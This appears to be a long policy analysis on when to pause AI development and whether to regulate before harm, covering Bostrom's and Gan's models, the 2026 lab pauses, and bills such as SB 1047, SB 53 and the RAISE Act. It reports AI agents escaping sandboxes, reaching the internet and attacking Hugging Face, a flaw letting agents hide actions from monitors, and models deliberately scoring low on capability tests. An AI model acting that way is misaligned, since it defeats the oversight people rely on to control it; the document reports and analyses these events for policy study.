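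A more detailed model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up at the start of that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year or less after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5% or less, and cuts the risk by nearly half.

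If AGI would otherwise take ten years to build, and safety research would progress slowly until then, a planner who controlled both the time before AGI and the pause after it would skip the ten years but keep the pause. In many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best plan is similar. He calls it "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

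The best length for a pause also depends on how many people are dying of other causes. In the scenario with a starting risk of 50%, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine has already brought death rates down to those of a healthy 20-year-old. For the same reason, an old or sick person has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does.

### Future generations and consent

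In all these calculations, Bostrom counts only people alive now, not future generations. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says that anyone deciding which timing is best overall would need to consider other factors, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later. This criticizes Bostrom's priorities but doesn't show that his calculations are wrong. But Häggström also objects that the models leave out many living people's concern for what happens after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those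 already alive. He thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

Including future generations would change the results a lot. Suppose extinction would also destroy a future worth as much as the long lives of everyone now living, and that delay alone would not reduce that future's value. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to about seven years. If the future is worth ten times as much as those lives, the best wait is about 28 years.

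Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether people do care that much. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not see human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on problems like nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for their current citizens. Another reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. This is a strong reply, because even moderate concern for the future is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

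The same reader objected that earlier generations could have used this reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. On Bostrom's first model, a medieval king with 40 years to live should have accepted a 95% chance of human extinction for a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life for everyone. If he had, the people alive today would almost certainly never have been born.

Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told a reader with a similar worry that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding who makes the choice. That is fair, but the surgery comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only one life, while a developer that launches superintelligence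 would risk everyone's, including those of people who would rather wait.

### State hazard and step hazard

The heart patient faces one risk that accumulates every day and another that comes all at once with the operation. Bostrom made the same distinction for dangerous technologies in a 2014 book, and the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to the pace of AI development. Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and it builds up as long as the model is running. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

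In Gan's model, the total hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the amount of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A lab that develops at half the pace has half the step hazard each month but needs twice as many months. Its total step hazard therefore stays the same, but state hazard builds up for twice as long. Slowing down makes the lab safer only if it uses the extra time to increase *S*.

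Suppose operating a model carries a hazard of 1% a month and moving to its successor adds 10%. If the lab takes three months to build the successor, the cumulative hazard is about 13%. If it takes six months and learns nothing, the total rises to 16%. If it uses the extra three months to halve the hazard of the move, the total falls to 11%.

Gan's simulations show the same pattern. One rule limits capability research to 7.7% of a lab's computing power, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

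A full pause works differently because it stops step hazard while it lasts. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The lab waits while its model is still weak, and its computing power keeps growing, so it later spends less time at the dangerous levels. This result assumes that developing twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If the hazard more than doubles, catching up quickly after a pause could make things worse. Bostrom also lists a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire.

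### Capping both danger and delay

A government might want to promise to keep the monthly hazard below a *risk ceiling* and, to stop a rival state from catching up, to reach each advance by a *development deadline*. Gan shows that the government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

The numbers in Gan's main scenario are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The deadline allows another 12 months, or 30 in total. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% a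 month each.

Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1. At this rate, the catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average.) The hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures), well within the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take more than 34 months, and no plan could satisfy both promises. To finish within 30 months, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30).

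Even 57% may not be enough, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore describes a plan called *learn-then-replay*. The lab first spends up to a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path. If the lab waits a full year and its computing power quadruples, that path takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety.

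| Lowest productivity the government must allow for, as a share of the assumed level | Can it promise both caps? | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | |
| 69% | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

In each of the last two rows, the probability of catastrophe is about 8% if productivity is exactly at that row's level. At 69%, the plan gives customers nothing until month 30.

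A hazard ceiling alone does not ensure low risk. If a group of companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk in the table is much lower because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time.

These figures should not guide policy directly. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, but reports checking all the output. The inputs are one group's judgments. The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's view that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan also set the ceiling so that one way of enforcing it would use exactly 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, so the scenario can't be evidence that a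 real ceiling would be achievable in that time.

Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the lab would need only about two halvings, taking about six months. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the required productivity does not change.

Whatever the exact numbers, a government cannot guarantee both a strict ceiling and a short delay if safety research might achieve almost nothing. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore help the government decide what it can promise.

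### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom would wait to pause until AGI exists, but in Gan's main scenario a pause works best at the beginning. Gan considers a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. Starting it immediately cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Early safety research protects every later model, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when it is too late to learn much.

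Gan also tests assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as models improve, it is best to start the pause in the ninth month. But waiting until then only slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

They also disagree about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful model while studying it. In Bostrom's main models, people go on dying of ordinary causes during the pause, but the unreleased AGI adds no danger of its own. He also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible. If the death rate doubles, the best pause in the scenario with a starting risk of 20% falls from 1.3 years to under seven months. The break-ins during testing in 2026 showed that a model can be dangerous before release,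 so a late pause is much more attractive if the developer can contain the model securely.

### The pauses of 2026

After those break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. Much of the stopped work was *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Pause | What the company stopped | How long | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
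| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Had AI agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Reviewed the incidents, built monitoring tools |

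None of these was a complete halt. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also says raising its security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

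OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company's test agents then found ways to break out of restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

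Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the start of September, but OODA Loop reports that some high-risk environments were still on hold for manual review or better monitoring. So these pauses were over by December, except possibly in Anthropic's remaining environments.

All of them were far shorter than the pauses in Bostrom's or Gan's main scenarios. At the productivity Gan assumes, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research for two weeks would reduce later hazards by only about 10%. The comparison is rough because Gan's scenario starts with more capable AI than the companies had in 2026. It probably also overstates how much the companies reduced later hazards, because much of their work went into containing models, which does little to make a model's goals safer.

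The September pause gives some support to Bostrom's view that researchers learn quickly once they have the real system. In 11 days, OpenAI's agents found flaws that its staff had missed, including one in a data compression tool that many other organisations use. Some of the improvements should also make models less dangerous to operate after a pause ends. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the work if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic says it has built a similar tool.

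Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a pause should last until a company meets reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she sees OpenAI's August pause as a good sign. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about length in a model with safety tests, where the best policy is to launch if the tests go well and keep waiting if they don't. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2.

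Someone still has to decide whether a company has met the standard, and in 2026 the companies decided for themselves. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and little more than three weeks later a research model got onto the internet. The work done in August may have prevented worse incidents, but it had not made the research environments secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its released products, but three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood had still not verified those fixes.

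## The case for acting before harm, and the demand for evidence

In 2026 AI companies decided for themselves when to pause and when to resume. A legislature could take over some of those decisions by passing ex ante rules, but it would have to write them before anyone had seen the harm in question. People who want such rules usually argue along these lines:

1. Some harms from AI are irreversible.
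2. Some of these may come without smaller harms first to serve as a warning.
3. Rules take time to write and to take effect.
4. Lawmakers can write useful rules early at a bearable cost.
5. So some rules should come before the harm.

### Testing the argument

Hardly anyone denies that AI could cause irreversible harm, such as deaths, but people disagree about how likely such harm is and how soon it might come. Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew this lesson from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. Supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety, but they disagreed about how likely and how imminent various harms were.

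Smaller cyberattacks often give warning of larger ones, but an engineered pathogen might come without such a warning. AI capabilities can also increase suddenly, as Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* (2025). AI systems might spend months just short of being able to speed up AI research on a large scale, then gain that ability through a fairly minor improvement. A regulator watching jobs and economic growth would notice the change too late.

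AI laws take time to come into force. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and a narrower successor, SB 53, took effect 15 months later, on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was proposed. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a law took effect 15 months after a closed developer found a dangerous ability, anyone might be able to download a similar model almost a year before the law applied.

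Governments can act faster by emergency order. The US Department of Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in three days, but that order worked because Anthropic still held the weights.

Most of the dispute is about the downsides of acting early. Lawmakers also have to assume that early rules would reduce the harm, an assumption missing from the list above. Leicht describes how the EU's lawmakers repeatedly fell behind changes in the technology. They began with rules for particular AI systems in use, then hurriedly added duties for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began to get better results by giving models more computing power while they answer, which a training threshold does not measure. A more pessimistic essay in Law & Liberty argues that the field changes too quickly and unpredictably for officials to screen, and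 that licensing would discourage American companies.

### SB 1047 and the case for waiting

SB 1047 would have covered developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. They would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the bill's sponsors accepted its suggestions.

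Several members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter argued that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Newsom's veto message also called for an approach based on empirical evidence, but he objected to the bill's target as well as its timing. Strange Loop Canon quotes his complaint that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* reports that he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". By his own count, he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session.

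Dean Ball, the policy analyst who writes Hyperdimensional, made the fullest case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024). He thought it better for lawmakers to wait until someone had clearly demonstrated a potential for catastrophe. They could then write a bill for the most likely dangers, and the evidence would probably lead the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job than California, to act. He wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if such evidence came soon.

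Ball argued that anyone who thought this would be too late had to believe three things together:

- Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody will control those models, because a developer publishes them, a closed developer controls them badly, or a malicious group builds its own.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

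He found a sudden leap fairly plausible, at least in hacking, because the damage depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill. He doubted that companies such as Meta or Mistral would publish a model once a closed competitor had shown such models were dangerous. He found indifference the hardest to believe, given how quickly American governments took control of daily life during the pandemic.

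Other critics stress that laws can also be hard to undo. The Dispatch points out that regulators have the option to wait too, and Civitas Institute notes that legislatures rarely repeal laws. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a recurring pattern in which wonder leads to fear and then to legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experiments. Lin (2024), in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, argued by contrast that making SB 1047 law was the best way to improve it, which assumes the legislature would have returned to it.

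### How Ball's predictions have held up

Events in 2026 matched some of what Ball expected. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. Anyone following the trend had a warning, because, as Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, this ability was about on trend for a model of its size and training, and people had forecast it for years.

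He was also right that officials would pay attention. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called in bank leaders after the Mythos announcement, and export controls followed in June.

Ball's confidence in developers' control looks weaker. He expected closed developers to catch customers who misused their models, but he did not discuss a developer's own agents breaking out during a test. He also relied on the caution of Western companies that answer to investors, but some of the strongest open models now come from Chinese developers. None of these models is known to have caused a catastrophe, so his prediction about control has not failed outright.

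His argument is weakest where he claims that his opponents' case depends on policymakers being indifferent. Attentive policymakers can also be slow, or act without producing a better law. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht described the American response as a series of executive scrambles that officials often partly reversed, and reported that the administration had just refused to publish its long-awaited framework for AI risks. In October the United States still had no federal licensing or compulsory independent testing for frontier models, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complains.

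Ball has since changed his position. Soon after the 2024 veto, he told a Lawfare podcast that requiring transparency about safety plans was a good idea. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he still opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, but supports rules on catastrophic misuse because the danger "is not hypothetical" any more. He gives three further reasons: defence is a core task of the state, companies have little incentive to prevent losses larger than they could pay, and the state will get involved anyway. He wants to define the role of security agencies in advance because he fears they will otherwise try to monopolise advanced AI.

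This is roughly what Ball had committed himself to in his 2024 argument once there was evidence, at least for cyberattacks. He now favours national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private organisations that inspect the largest developers. He rejects licensing because he doubts that one agency could understand so many kinds of risk or withstand political pressure. He has also warned the podcaster Rob Wiblin that premature rules could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026), so he now works for one of the companies that such rules would cover.

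### How much evidence to demand

The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the lawmakers' problem an "evidence dilemma". It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the danger of acting early is entrenching measures that do not work.

Some people resolve the dilemma by demanding strong evidence before any action. Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) endorses the view of Mani Basharzad, a researcher at the Institute of Economic Affairs, that governments should respond to the effects AI is having and for now "should do nothing". Basharzad cites the economist John Cochrane's remark that AI is visible everywhere except in the productivity and labour statistics. That is a reasonable point against emergency measures on jobs, but it has little bearing on misuse, since labour statistics would not show that a model could help someone break into a power station.

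A more moderate group wants the standard of proof to rise with the size of the commitment. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard.

Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can make the firms lose a case. Published research is also skewed, because some problems are easier to measure than others, as explicit prejudice in a model's answers is easier to measure than subtle bias, and because large technology companies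 fund or employ many of the researchers.

A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules limit how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now.

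Waiting has option value only if it brings information, and a legislature may learn little by waiting if companies keep what they know to themselves. This is a strong objection to delaying regulation in order to learn. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* argues that even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would only count against requiring developers to pass them, and governments would still need reports on the tests to develop better ones.

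The disagreement with Bommasani's group is smaller than it first appears, because the group also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Casper and colleagues object that the group left the role of regulators vague. They also point out that five of the group's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are relevant to readers, but they do not make the group's argument wrong.

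### The lessons of tobacco and climate change

To show how people have used demands for evidence before, Casper and colleagues print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess the speakers. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action, and the other is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard demands for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

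The similar wording should make people suspicious when an industry asks for more research, but the cases differ in an important way. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so by 1965 the tobacco industry was casting doubt on existing evidence. Opponents of SB 1047 were talking about models that nobody had built yet.

Other cases would give a different impression. According to an essay in Lawfare, Elisha Otis's lifts caused panic and attracted a mass of regulation despite many successful demonstrations. Even that example is disputable, because inspections may be one reason people now use lifts without worrying. A handful of historical cases can show that people who ask for more evidence sometimes profit from the delay, but not how often early alarm is justified.

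### What governments require developers to reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. These include a government AI institute, registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, reports on security and computing power, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. They also compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The totals below are sums of their ratings.

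| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The totals are rough because they give every goal the same weight and do not measure how well each jurisdiction enforces its rules. Brazil's score is also generous, since its bill had passed only the Senate. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues think such comparisons would push companies to match the industry's best practice.

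Casper and colleagues describe the burden of a process rule such as registration as practically negligible, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration but less so for a full outside assessment of every frontier model. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to do most of these things voluntarily. Critics also worry that reports will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say it would be because lawmakers had found the information persuasive.

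American states have filled some of the gaps since then. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the group mostly recommended policies like those he had just vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. SB 53 took the same approach. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, it set no particular safety standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

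The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties in the version of SB 53 that the legislature passed. The figures for the RAISE Act come from Mondaq and from New York Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed it in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never, vetoed in 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
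| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, under a written safety plan | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and do not lie about catastrophic risks | Publish information about safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This covers OpenAI's agents, which escaped during internal use. But OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to them within 55 days of their first escape, so the whole episode could fit between two assessments. The law, which had been in force for more than six months by then, could make a developer disclose a danger but did not require the developer to fix it.

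Under a related EU duty, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that it is uncertain which incidents this covers.

California has therefore tried something close to what the critics of SB 1047 recommended, by waiting, consulting experts and passing a different law. This was an improvement for those who mainly feared premature standards, but those who wanted a duty of care waited 15 months longer for a weaker law. An article from LawAI argues against taking the same approach to the RAISE Act. It notes that both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as drafted in 2025, let companies choose their own safety measures, barred private lawsuits and capped penalties. An even better law might be possible, but any law would involve some trade-offs.

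### Rules that take effect when a danger appears

Lawmakers could also pass a strict rule now that binds developers only after a test shows that a model has a specified ability. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, for example, the law might forbid its developer to publish the weights. This *capability trigger* resembles Ball's original proposal because strict limits apply only after someone demonstrates the danger. But the legislature would already have passed the law, which could save the roughly 15 months it would otherwise need.

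Leicht doubts that triggers would work well in practice. If the condition is vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, companies can't tell when the rule will apply. If it is precise, such as a score on a particular test, a developer could train its model to stay below the threshold, or the model could deliberately do badly. He also sees little political reward in passing a law that does nothing for years.

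A trigger that depends on demonstrated ability does little good if the demonstration comes after the weights are public, so the law would also need to require testing before publication. Even then, the trigger would miss abilities that the tests failed to find.

Companies already use their own triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks the dangers of the company's models, with "critical" as the highest level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one model. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether models reach such thresholds. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and according to AFP it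 began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so the classification changed what customers received. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether the model met it and chose the consequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest making rules less dependent on model thresholds by regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. American law takes this approach with banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. A duty to run a competent security programme would then still apply if developers changed how they train models. This approach would not cover a small company that managed to build something dangerous cheaply.

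### A threshold based on irreversibility

*Beyond Remediation* proposes that lawmakers decide when to add ex ante safeguards by asking whether anyone could repair the harm. Its definition of an "effectively irreversible" harm is similar to the one used here. It assigns different legal responses to four kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies |
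| A product causes irreversible harm to particular people | Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault |
| A product causes irreversible harm across a whole system | Precautions built into the technology beforehand |
| AI replaces workers by functioning as intended | Economic policy to help people through the transition |

The built-in precautions include traceable human oversight, labels showing where content came from, and interfaces that slow users down. The paper addresses misinformation, defamation and large-scale job losses, but the same method could apply to the events of 2026. Replacing the passwords stolen from Hugging Face would be an ordinary remedy. Exposing one customer's private records would call for strict liability. Publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic would require precautions before release.

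Sorting harms by reversibility has an advantage over a threshold for computing power, which can catch a large but harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. But harms that develop gradually are hard to classify. Misinformation may spread widely and still fade once people correct it, and a displaced worker may or may not find an equally good job. A regulator would often have to predict how well people will recover, and companies would have a strong incentive to predict a quick recovery. Regulators would also need to ask how likely a harm is, since an irreversible harm may be improbable.

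Other writers would focus on preparing governments to act. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern AI well takes a long time, so officials who wait for the uncertainty to end before starting may not be ready. LawAI describes the plan as avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building institutions, channels for information and legal powers. Creating emergency powers in advance is riskier than setting up a team of testers, because a later government might abuse those powers.

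### What the events of 2026 settled

After 2026, it is hard to argue that dangerous abilities in AI are purely speculative. Even some sceptics of AI catastrophe accept this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but argues that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The attack does not show that AI will cause an irreversible catastrophe, and it reveals little about pathogens.

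Many opponents of strict controls now also ask how to act before harm rather than whether to. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a national version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with an emergency power to shut systems down and licensing for the very largest companies. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules. He worries that if the federal official in charge did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could. Supporters of early action would then have given up state rules as a fallback in exchange for a federal law that might not be used.

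Others concluded from the summer's incidents that reporting and testing are far too weak. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing development would do nothing about the danger of extinction, and that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban it in the UK and require the government to seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with a similar aim. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, instead endorses a call to stop work until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

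Miotti's case depends on the claim that nobody could correct a mistake after losing control of a superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he adds that research into controlling AI is falling far behind the growth in its abilities. If he is right, a rule that takes effect only after someone demonstrates superintelligence would come too late. But a ban must define what it forbids. Miotti describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. By the time a system clearly met that description, nobody could enforce the ban, so the law would have to prohibit some earlier, less dangerous step. Lawmakers would then have to choose a threshold, which is the same problem that makes capability triggers difficult.

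In reply, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway AI a staple of science fiction and argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by helping scientists design a vaccine against a new virus. A ban could therefore take away a defence against other irreversible harms. Miotti would allow other AI development to continue, so the strength of this objection depends on whether scientists would need superintelligence to design the vaccine. The article also says governments should give priority to building the expertise to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, so it does not defend waiting for harm.

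American voters seem to favour early rules. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds majorities of 290 and 67. A ban on superintelligence would need those majorities if the president opposed it. Wiblin expects broad support for making companies protect their model weights from theft, and perhaps for whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and off-switches. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to choose light regulation.

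## Making law after harm has occurred

After an AI system harms someone, a court can order the company responsible to pay damages under existing law, and a legislature can pass a new law. The prospect of damages can make a company careful before any harm occurs, whereas a law passed after the harm mostly helps prevent future ones.

Lawsuits can lead to large payments and change what a company does next, without any new law. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed that month to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but accepted limits on teenagers' use and an independent auditor. However, thousands of these cases had been in the courts since 2022, and the children had grown older in the meantime.

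### When the threat of damages works

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules:

- **Who knows more about the risk.** If a firm understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability has an advantage, because the firm can choose its own precautions.
- **Whether the firm could pay for all the harm.** A firm has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns.
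- **Whether victims would sue.** A firm can ignore harm that nobody notices or can trace to it.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts mostly cost money after an accident, whereas regulators cost money every year.

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The table shows the most that society and the company should each be willing to pay for the measure.

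| | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company could pay in damages | $1 billion | $100 billion |
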